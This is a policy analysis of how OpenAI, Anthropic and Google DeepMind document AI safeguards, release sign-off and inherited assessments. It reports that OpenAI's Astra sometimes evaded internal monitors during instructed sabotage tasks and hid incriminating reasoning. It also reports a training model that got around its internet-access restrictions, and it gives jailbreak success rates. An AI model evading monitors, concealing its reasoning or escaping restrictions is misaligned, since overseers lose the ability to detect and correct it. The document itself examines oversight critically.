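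A drop from 56% to zero is a large improvement in the situation that OpenAI had most reason to fix. It is weaker evidence about other situations, because a model can learn to behave well in a familiar scenario or may detect that it is being tested. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to explain how the honeypot test relates to Astra's training. It also added a caution, which should have been in the card at release, that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

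The monitor is the second layer, and it has gaps. It runs alongside Astra's work, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. It doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another, the monitor can't connect some requests because no lasting record links them, and it can raise an alert but can't automatically stop the conversation.

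Astra also controls its chain of thought better than Sol did and is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning. When OpenAI told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks and avoid detection, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. The two layers, alignment training and monitoring, are therefore less independent than they look, because a model whose alignment training had failed would also be the most likely to hide its reasoning from the monitor.

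OpenAI's framework covers this case under the research category "undermining safeguards". If the model is High or Critical, the framework says the safeguards case must be "robust to the discovered capability and/or propensity". OpenAI has responded publicly that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also says it found no reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. These are good reasons to think Astra is unlikely to use the ability, but they don't show that the safeguards would work if it did.

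The card gives even less evidence about how well Astra's weights are protected from theft. OpenAI lists controls such as encryption, network isolation and monitoring for exfiltration, but it doesn't say what kind of attacker they should stop or give results from any test of them.

### Whether OpenAI set a bar before the tests

OpenAI published an indicative threshold for each of the ten biology tests of Astra's abilities, but none for the tests of its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, but readers can't tell whether a rate of 85% would have delayed the release.

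Critics raised this problem as soon as version 2 of the framework came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from AI Lab Watch, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. The post does describe the listed protections against misuse as sensible directions.

The lack of a standard matters more at Critical because, under the framework, OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI's public specification is very short. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious actors from using Astra for the attacks in the Critical definition, and must quickly spot and stop misaligned actions that could do serious damage. In the same post, it announced that Astra's safeguards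 were sufficient for release and described a new wave of red-teaming (attacks by testers looking for weaknesses) as still in progress. OpenAI may have set a more detailed standard internally, and it may have had enough evidence by then, but outsiders did not see the standard before OpenAI announced its conclusion.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that it has an internal standard and that a model can fail it. It delayed its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions are better evidence of a real standard than any sentence in the card, since a company without one would probably not have held back a finished flagship model. But outsiders can't tell from them where the standard is set, or what GPT-6.1 Astra lacked that Astra had.

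OpenAI seems to accept that its documentation should improve. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI writes that this documentation would ideally reach the level of the safety cases used in the aviation and nuclear industries. It calls these an "aspirational north star" but doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous yet. The post is about training, but a safeguards report for a release is the same type of argument.

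### Anthropic's ASL-3 reports of May 2025

Anthropic had published a much fuller argument 16 months earlier. When it released Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) maps each protection to a criterion in the policy. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of the internal safeguards report.

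Anthropic kept the weapons scenarios secret but described the attacker. It assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making such a weapon takes many steps and often fails. The novice would therefore need a "highly effective universal jailbreak", a technique that works on most questions in the field without making the model much less useful. OpenAI makes a similar assumption about biology, saying it worries less about a single response getting past one layer of safeguards.

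The policy's phrase "robust to persistent attempts" was as vague as OpenAI's, but Anthropic said it took the phrase to mean identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged stricter readings, such as blocking every path or stopping 100% of attempts, and explained why it rejected them. Although one could object that Anthropic published this reading in the same document that found the standard met, readers can see exactly what it claims to have achieved and decide whether that is enough.

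The test results came with their limits:

| Test | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak challenge | Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight; they needed about 50 hours on average | Earlier classifiers, trained on chemical weapons |
| Known jailbreak methods applied to 25 harmful biology questions | Release candidate blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples | Only known methods |
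| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | Release candidate blocked 98.3%, against 93.1% for the earlier system | Attacks on an older version |
| Training on new attacks | Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53% | More false alarms on ordinary biology questions |

The first row has the best evidence about human attackers, but that evidence applies least well to the deployed product. The classifiers Anthropic deployed with Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons, whereas challenge participants had attacked a system that guarded against chemical ones. The deployed classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust.

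Anthropic then estimated how often the protection would fail, which OpenAI did not do for Astra. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on 10 to 20% of days or fewer, which is at most 73 days a year.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the threat model. A jailbreak that Anthropic closes within days is of limited use to a weapons project that needs help for months, but 73 days would be alarming if one long session could produce a usable plan. Anthropic said that it had no confident view on how likely such short-term help was, but thought that sustained advice mattered far more, and it left short-term threats out of its primary analysis. The conclusion depends more on this assumption than on any single test, and outside biosecurity experts can dispute the assumption because Anthropic published it.

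In its policy, Anthropic had estimated in advance that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security. It later reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent roles". This meets the estimate only narrowly and under a generous definition, but outsiders can at least see that. Anthropic also named the attackers in scope, such as criminal groups and corporate spies, and those out of scope, such as states that target the company specifically.

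### Judging safeguards across models

Since version 3 of its policy, Anthropic has put this material in its risk reports. In the first report's chapter on known weapons, from February 2026, Anthropic argues that weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4 add little risk even without strong protections, and that classifiers and other measures keep the risk from stronger models low. Overall, it concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

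The main advantage of a periodic report is that Anthropic can compare its earlier predictions with what happened. Anthropic quoted its estimate of one day in five to ten and reported that it was not aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. It counts a jailbreak as "publicly known" if an internet search for terms like "jailbreak" would readily turn it up, so outsiders could have contradicted this claim. Anthropic also found none in its searches of private forums, but it admits that it may have failed to get into the places where people trade jailbreaks.

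The comparison also showed that jailbreaks testers reported privately took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. Its original estimate relied partly on quick fixes, which it had said it could often make within 1 to 10 days. Anthropic didn't publish the actual times, but promised to return to the subject in its next report.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring, which searches past conversations for signs of jailbreaks, because the results weren't useful enough to act on. In May 2025 it had listed this measure under two criteria, defence in depth and monitoring. The change may be sensible, but anyone who read only the 2025 documents would still count offline monitoring among the protections.

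Anthropic also described its exemptions from the classifiers. Since November 2025, it has granted them to individuals in large organisations rather than to the whole organisation. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users. Any number of US government users with the right clearance could use a version that doesn't require classifiers. Other exemptions covered a few hundred people. None of this is specific to one model, so it would fit awkwardly in a system card.

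Readers no longer get a set of test results for the protections around each new model. Anthropic writes that it has altered the classifiers repeatedly since May 2025 and generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change. But the February chapter contains no new blocking rates to replace the 2025 ones, which describe a system that Anthropic no longer uses in that form. Anthropic also changed its criterion. It now applies its recommendation for the industry, that a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and it concluded that its own argument was strong enough.

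### What Google publishes after an alert

Google DeepMind publishes less about safeguards than either of the other two companies. When Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, Google disclosed the alert and published test scores, but it published no argument that its protections were adequate.

The comparison with Astra is a little unfair to Google, because a model that triggers an alert may still be well below the critical level, and Google has less to prove at that stage. A fairer test will be what Google publishes when a model reaches that level, because release will then depend on an internal safety case.

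### What developers withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep part of a safeguards report secret. A list of the weapons scenarios that most worry a company would show attackers which ones are most promising, and Anthropic withheld its scenarios to avoid encouraging attempts. A description of the requests each classifier misses would help someone write a jailbreak. OpenAI showed its biology scenarios to selected third parties instead of publishing them, which is a reasonable compromise.

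Developers also withhold information for reasons unrelated to attackers. Anthropic's note on redactions in its Frontier Safety Roadmap mentions protecting sensitive intellectual property as well as keeping information from threat actors. Anthropic also withheld preliminary analyses from its 2025 safeguards report. These may be legitimate business concerns, but a reader who sees only that information is missing can't tell which reason applies.

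The critics' best reply is that much of a company's argument for its safeguards would be useless to an attacker. A company could publish the standard it used, the design of its tests and its estimate of the remaining risk without revealing any weaknesses. Anthropic did this in 2025 while keeping its weapons scenarios secret, so it is hard to argue that companies can't.

| | OpenAI, Astra card | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
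|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for "enough" | Two general sentences, in a separate post | Its own reading of the policy, with stricter readings rejected | A "strong argument" about individuals and small teams |
| Test design and results | Detailed for refusals; severity criteria incomplete | Detailed, with limits | Mostly a record of events since May 2025 |
| Remaining risk | No estimate | A jailbreak available one day in 5–10, or less | "Very low but not negligible" |
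| Where it left material out | Mostly unmarked | Partly marked | Marked |

There are three objections to the reply. An attacker who learns that a jailbreak takes a skilled person about 50 hours knows how much time to plan for, although a bug bounty with published rewards reveals nearly as much. A pass mark can tempt a company to train its model specifically to pass the test. A number for the remaining risk may look more precise than it is, as Anthropic recognised when it declined to quantify the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic's estimate of how often jailbreaks would be available mostly avoids this problem, because people can observe their availability.

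The difference in the last row of the table affects whether readers can tell that something was left out. Anthropic's February report kept the headings of removed passages, so readers can see that Anthropic considered a seventh way for attackers to get help and removed the description. OpenAI published a summary, which doesn't show where material was omitted. If its internal report contained a serious reservation about Astra's monitor, the summary could leave it out without readers being able to tell.

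Employees and outside reviewers can partly make up for this. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, who could notice if the public version were misleading. An outsider with access to a full safeguards report could confirm that the summary is fair without revealing the report's details.

OpenAI may soon need a public standard for sufficient safeguards to carry out its own proposal. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports a blog post in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose requiring every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past successive capability thresholds. They want common standards so that a careful company doesn't fall behind a careless one, and they would start with monitorability, which declined in Astra. Rivals can't hold each other to this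 requirement unless they agree on what counts as sufficient and can see each other's evidence.

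## Who decided, and what the card says about sign-off

Even when a company's specialists think its safeguards are good enough, someone with authority has to approve the model's release. No outsiders attend the meetings where this sign-off happens. The public learns about it from a sentence or two in the system card and from former employees.

### Who has authority at each company

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, further tests or stronger protections, but its guidance goes to leadership "for final decisions", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group's members are OpenAI staff, so they advise people they ultimately answer to. In September 2024, OpenAI gave the board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release, but it describes the committee's role as oversight and not as approval.

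Leadership can therefore release a model against the group's advice without breaking the procedure, as long as leadership itself concludes that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If an outsider learned that the group had objected to a release, that would be important information about the decision, but it would not establish a breach.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a commitment to record in writing why OpenAI considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. OpenAI says it draws on the advisory group's recommendations and, "as available and appropriate", on outside experts. This record would answer most of an outsider's questions about sign-off, but the commitment is only to write it, not to publish it.

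At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. Under version 2.2 of the policy, they had to share any decision to release, and the evidence, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. They did not need approval from either body, but the trust's members, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, would at least know about the decision.

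Under version 3.0, the two officers still sign off, but on the periodic risk report instead of a determination about each model. Someone at Anthropic surely still approves each release. But if a model comes out between two reports and is not significantly more capable than its predecessors, the officers may approve the relevant risk report months before or after the release, and there is no model-specific determination by them for the card to record.

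Version 3 is stricter in one situation. If a risk report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must approve it, whereas previously Anthropic only had to inform them. Outsiders can look for that approval in the report, and it matters because this is the argument a company under commercial pressure would be most tempted to use.

Google DeepMind leaves open which body decides. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it listed three candidates: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's company-wide Trust and Compliance Council. It introduced them with "such as", so approval by any one of them, or by a similar body, would satisfy the text. A reader who learns that "a governance body" found a safety case adequate can't tell whether its members were safety researchers or executives from the parent company.

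| | Who advises | Who decides | Who oversees | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board committee | A release |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Internal authors and critics of the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, informed before release | A model and its protections |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Internal authors and critics of the risk report | The same two officers; in one case also the board and trust | Board and trust | A report on a group of models |
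| Google DeepMind | The developers who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | AGI Safety Council, through periodic reviews | A model's safety case |

### How cards describe the decision

A complete account of sign-off would include which body reviewed the evidence, what it recommended, whether leadership accepted the recommendation, the dates, and any dissent. Developers include little of this in the main sentences announcing their determinations.

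| Card | Wording | Who decides in that sentence |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group "determined" that the model was below High | The advisory group |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | "we have decided to deploy" it under ASL-3 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | "we have decided to treat" its reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "our first model to reach the Critical level" in cybersecurity | Nobody |

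OpenAI was most specific about the reviewing body in the o3 card. Its statement there attributes a finding to the advisory group but leaves out leadership, which decided to release the model. Anthropic's headline statement about Opus 4 was vaguer, but the card describes the process elsewhere. One internal team reports on the model's capabilities, a second criticises the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decide. This tells readers who was responsible, but it describes the company's standing process, so it doesn't show how carefully the two officers considered the decision on Opus 4.

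The GPT-5 wording, "decided to treat", makes it clear that OpenAI made a choice under uncertainty. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI instead wrote about the Critical level as if it were a property of the model, like its size. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, similarly says that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". But the published evidence only partly fitted the definition, so deciding that Astra met it involved a good deal of judgement.

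These sentences don't show that the advisory group did less for Astra than for o3. Editors change the wording of summaries for many reasons, and OpenAI writes in the Astra card that the internal safeguards report informed its decision to launch. But readers can't tell from the headline determination whether the group recommended the launch or whether leadership added conditions.

None of the four sentences gives a date for the decision. OpenAI has shown that it can provide one. Two days before the release, it announced its determination that Astra was Critical, so outsiders could see that the determination came before the launch. They can verify few other facts about sign-off. The order matters because a group that reviews a model after the company has set the launch date is under much more pressure to approve it.

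The four sentences don't record dissent either. Anthropic has sometimes admitted doubt, as it did about Opus 4.6. That is more candid than stating only a conclusion, but Anthropic expressed the doubt as a company, so readers can't tell whether any particular reviewer thought the model had crossed the threshold.

A company could fix most of this with one sentence, such as "the advisory group recommended release on 28 August, with one member opposed, and the chief executive accepted the recommendation on 30 August" (an invented example). Publishing this would not help attackers. The best objection is that reviewers may speak less freely if they expect the company to publish their disagreements. A company worried about this could leave out the vote but still give the dates and say whether leadership followed the advice.

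### What a sign-off statement is worth

A system card's statement that a body reviewed the evidence is weak evidence that its members deliberated. "Reviewed" could describe a week of argument or a short meeting to approve a summary that members received that morning.

For OpenAI, readers also can't tell how closely leadership followed the advisory group's recommendation. The group might have recommended release without reservation, asked for more tests that leadership refused, or asked for stronger protections that the company added only in part. If leadership then approved the release, OpenAI could in each case truthfully write that the group had reviewed the model and leadership had approved it. The sentence about o3, by contrast, would be false if the group had concluded that o3 was High.

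Sign-off statements are still useful because they establish who is responsible. If Anthropic writes that two officers made a determination, those two people can't later say they never saw the evidence. Journalists, board members and courts know whom to ask. The more specific the statement is, the more people can contradict it. Advisory group members know what they recommended, and so do the staff who prepared their papers. Other employees may ask for a summary, so a fairly large number of people may be able to notice a false statement.

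California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives such statements some extra weight. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their published frameworks, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with OpenAI's revenue. An investigation would probably worry a company more than the fine, because the state could ask for the records behind the statement. A vague statement gives an investigator much less to test, and lawyers who review a card before publication presumably know this.

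### Insider accounts from 2023 to 2026

Insiders have contradicted AI companies' accounts of their reviews, but seldom a specific sentence in a card. The earliest important case concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve releases. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article about the weeks before OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023. The Atlantic article is based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The directors had already discovered a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols, and counted it among the things Altman had not been forthcoming about.

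In March 2024, after an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI said that the directors had removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This doesn't settle whether somebody broke the protocols, and both accounts could be true.

The most direct account of a rushed review is a July 2024 Washington Post report on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. Employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for testing catastrophic risks had to fit its work into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The GPT-4o card, which OpenAI published in August, gave the test results, but results alone could not show whether the launch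 date had been set before they were known.

Other accounts are about priorities. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. This is an unusually direct concession from a chief executive, but it did not have to cover a particular release or skipped step, because Leike had not named one.

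A few weeks later, several former OpenAI researchers signed an open letter along with current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of reprisals. OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024) quotes their complaint that companies had "only weak obligations" to share safety information with governments and none to share it with the public. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not address the point about obligations.

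There would probably be more of these accounts if speaking out had not put people's equity at risk. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI had since at least 2019 required people who left to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity, which was often most of what they had earned. The terms became public in May 2024 after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, and OpenAI then dropped them. Hardly any former employee had publicly disputed OpenAI's cards before then, but that is very weak evidence that the cards were right.

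In August 2026 a dispute arose over the staff who prepare the evidence for sign-off. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior members into other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts may describe the same reorganisation, and neither includes a claim that anyone skipped a review. The timing is awkward, though, because OpenAI had to decide only weeks later whether Astra was Critical.

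Most of the public testimony comes from OpenAI, but this does not show that reviews at the other companies were better. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say why he was leaving or describe any decision, so his letter is not evidence either way on whether Anthropic's sign-off worked.

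### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson is the insider who worked most closely on the cards. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, resigned at the start of October 2026, and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Mint quotes him as saying, "I led the writing of the safety reports we published with each major launch." He oversaw these reports for 12 frontier model launches.

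Press accounts differ slightly on his part in the Preparedness Framework. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* says he "helped draft" it, while 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*, a Bulgarian report based on Bloomberg's, says he led the drafting of the current version. Either way, he knew both the rules and the documents in which OpenAI reported on them.

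In the essay he criticizes OpenAI's culture. He argues that the company succeeded by trial and error, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared, and that this has become too dangerous as the models have become more capable. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as writing that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company fails to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He writes that AI companies need "something much closer to perfection the first time".

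In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson compared AI companies with commercial aviation. If a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box, other checks should catch the mistake before takeoff. He said that AI companies don't yet have that kind of infrastructure and that the government could make it an expectation.

His most concrete example is of safeguards failing. According to 24 Chasa, he said that a model in training got around its restrictions on internet access even after OpenAI had made changes in response to the summer's incidents. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to stop the model automatically. This is relevant to how much weight a safeguards determination deserves, but the failure happened during training, so it doesn't show that OpenAI misdescribed the released product's monitor, whose gaps it had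 disclosed in the Astra card.

None of the remarks in these press accounts is a claim that a system card was false, that OpenAI improperly left a result out of one, or that leadership overruled the advisory group. The closest is Robinson's remark to the journalist Ezra Klein, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while it went on training and deploying them. That is a serious charge, but it is about OpenAI's decisions and assumes that the warnings were true.

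His silence on accuracy is modest evidence that the cards contain no deliberate falsehoods, but almost no evidence about how well leadership deliberated before launches. It counts for more than a current employee's silence, because he had already given up his job and was willing to embarrass the company in public. If he had known of a serious falsehood in a card, an essay about OpenAI's carelessness would have been a natural place to mention it. On the other hand, he was responsible for the documents, so accusing them of falsehood would have meant accusing himself, and he may still have duties of confidentiality. In writing the reports, he would have seen what the testing teams sent him, but not necessarily what leadership said when it approved a launch.

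Robinson's account is also consistent with OpenAI having followed its framework in full. OpenAI could run every test, convene the advisory group, obtain leadership's approval and publish an accurate card, all at the frantic pace he describes. The framework leaves leadership to judge when risk is sufficiently minimised, and Robinson's complaint is that people with the company's habits and optimism make that judgement badly. Since he helped write the framework, his complaint is also some evidence that following it is not enough.

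OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, and that it is expanding its work with external evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch problems earlier in training. A spokesperson said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Publicly visible events support the last claim, such as the August pause and the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. But Robinson's objection is about how carefully OpenAI works between the pauses, and OpenAI did not say in its reply how long a review takes or how often one has changed the outcome.

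## Updated models and inherited assessments

Developers release updates, smaller versions and new products built on an existing model more often than new flagships, and they don't repeat every test each time. They often rely on inherited assessments, which are determinations about a new or updated model based on tests of an earlier or stronger one. OpenAI explained in version 2 of its framework that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and needs tests it can run quickly, with deeper investigations from time to time.

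Inheriting an assessment is often sensible, since a company that adjusts a chatbot's tone would learn little by testing it for weapons knowledge again. But inheriting one can also let a company release a more dangerous model without properly assessing it.

### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the older frameworks, developers had to test again after a set increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. The newer ones rely mostly on judgement.

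| Framework | When the developer must assess a model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta | Every frontier model, and at each doubling of effective compute during training |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that no existing safeguards report covers |
| Anthropic, version 2 | A model has four times the effective compute of the last one fully assessed, or six months of post-training improvements have accumulated |
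| Anthropic, version 3 | Every three to six months for its models as a group; at release if a model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
| Google DeepMind, version 1 | Each sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | A frontier model's first external release; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

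OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that version 2 covers. The first is any frontier model that it plans to release. The second is an agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. The third is a change in how people can use an existing model, if the change is big enough that the old reports no longer reasonably apply. The fourth is a minor update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The fourth example is slightly circular, because OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether the gain is unexpectedly large.

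The numerical triggers also had weaknesses. Outsiders could tell when Anthropic's six months had passed, but they could not check its figures for effective compute. A compute trigger can also miss improvements that need little extra training. But an outsider who thinks an update was "significantly" more capable now has no agreed measure to cite.

Anthropic's old rule also had a fixed reference point, the last model to have a full assessment. Without a fixed reference point, small changes can add up unnoticed. A model that gained 10% with each of five updates would end up 61% more capable, even if no single update looked significant.

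OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson said it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is dated the following day, so the beta version applied, and it promised evaluations only for frontier models. Whether the framework required OpenAI to evaluate GPT-4.1 therefore depended on whether it counted as a frontier model. A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. This amounts to a reasonable inherited assessment. But OpenAI published the o3 card two days after it released GPT-4.1, so on release day readers had no card for GPT-4.1 or for the stronger model that supposedly covered it.

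### The argument and its premises

When a developer inherits a full assessment, it is claiming that the new model adds no risk beyond what the company has already accepted. The claim depends on four premises:

- The developer assessed the earlier model properly.
- The new model is no more capable in the domain concerned.
- The new model's safeguards are at least as strong.
- People will use the new model under the same conditions.

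A developer that inherits only a capability determination still needs the premise about conditions, because tools and running time affect what a model can do, but it doesn't need the premise about safeguards.

If a strong model can't do something, a weaker one probably can't either, but if the strong model can, the weaker one may or may not be able to. A developer that treats a small model as High because a larger one was High is therefore taking a precaution, and if it is wrong, it has added some unnecessary safeguards. If it wrongly inherits a rule-out, it releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, so readers should spend most of their effort on inherited rule-outs.

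### GPT-5.6 Sol and its August update

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers new versions of Sol and Luna that the company put into ChatGPT on 6 August. OpenAI kept every determination from July, including that both models were High but not Critical in cybersecurity. It reasoned that their measured capabilities were similar to those of the July versions, "which are also below Critical".

Four weeks earlier this might have been enough. Since then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and critics had argued that the models involved met the definition of Critical. Sol had played only a small part in the break-in, so July's conclusion about the model may well have been right. But OpenAI did not explain in the August card why that conclusion still stood, though the card was an obvious place to do so.

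The published tests give little support for the comparison. OpenAI lists one cyber test for the Critical threshold, VulnLMP, which tests whether a model can find flaws in widely used software and build working exploits for them, but the card contains no result for it. Its cyber results come from hacking challenges, a set of web-application flaws and simulated networks. Sol scored 97.06% on the hacking challenges, which OpenAI considers saturated, so that test could hardly have shown an improvement.

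In biology, OpenAI ran two of its three tests for Critical. Sol scored 5.27% on protein binding and 12.55% on DNA design, far below both indicative thresholds. OpenAI skipped the third test, on virus shell packaging, because under its majority rule the result could not change the conclusion. The July version had come closest to the threshold on that test, which is the only one of the three that OpenAI kept for Astra.

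OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the threshold was probably correct. In an appendix to the Astra card, the company reports that the model fell short on all four tests OpenAI now uses. But in August the company relied on a majority vote among three tests, although its framework calls for a holistic judgement.

OpenAI ran no tests for AI self-improvement. It wrote that Sol had similar capabilities to the July release "across several intelligence evaluations", but did not name the evaluations.

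### Coding models that kept improving

OpenAI could not assume that its updated coding models were no more capable than their predecessors. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) covers GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. OpenAI carried over GPT-5's High determination in biology along with the safeguards, and inheriting a determination in this way is harmless. In cybersecurity, it reported "significant improvement" on hacking challenges and simulated networks, but said the Safety Advisory Group had still found the model below High. OpenAI therefore made a new determination in cybersecurity, but it published none of the scores behind it.

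Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) included some of the evidence, in a table of results for earlier models on simulated-network scenarios. GPT-5 failed all four scenarios for which the table reports its results, and GPT-5-Codex passed two of those four. Readers in September could not tell whether "significant improvement" meant a gain of about this size or a much larger one.

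The addendum also contains no conclusion on AI self-improvement, although GPT-5-Codex was built to write code. OpenAI says in its framework that it measures the tracked categories "during each covered deployment". Either OpenAI thought that the model could not plausibly reach the threshold, or it relied on the GPT-5 card without saying so. Both are defensible for a modest update, but OpenAI should have said in the addendum which it was.

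OpenAI tested its next two coding models much more fully. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, includes cyber results from three internal tests and from the outside tester Irregular.

| Model | Date | Cyber determination | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 September 2025 | Below High | Advisory group's finding, without scores |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 November 2025 | Below High | Not consistent enough at exploiting known kinds of flaws |
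| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | Below High | The same |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Treated as High | Precaution, without definitive evidence |

OpenAI last ruled out High capability only 49 days before it decided to treat a model as High, and that decision led to a separate dispute. The short gap doesn't show that the earlier conclusions were wrong, because OpenAI predicted in both the November and December cards that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future", and they did. It also explained that it had ruled out High because severe attacks require consistency, and even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, prevent operations at scale.

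The evidence for the December rule-out was mixed. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 72.7% of the simulated-network scenarios, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. But it solved more of the hardest hacking challenges than any earlier OpenAI model. On Irregular's other challenges, average success rose in a month from 41% to 80% in finding and exploiting flaws and from 37% to 79% in simulated network attacks, even though the December set left out the easy challenges.

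Part of that jump probably came from better testing. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could work across several context windows (the text a model can handle at once) by summarising its progress, a technique called compaction. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows and saw large gains. In November, Irregular didn't have time to experiment much with compaction and rated the model about the same as GPT-5 or slightly weaker. In December, Irregular ran its tests with automatic compaction switched on.

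Compaction, a method for managing long tasks, shows why compute is a poor trigger for reassessment. It changed what a model could do in cybersecurity, and anyone relying on a rule-out from a test without it would have underestimated the model. A rule-out with a small margin therefore doesn't last. OpenAI was right to retest both models, and readers should distrust any card that extends such a rule-out to a new model several months later.

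### Weaker models judged by stronger ones

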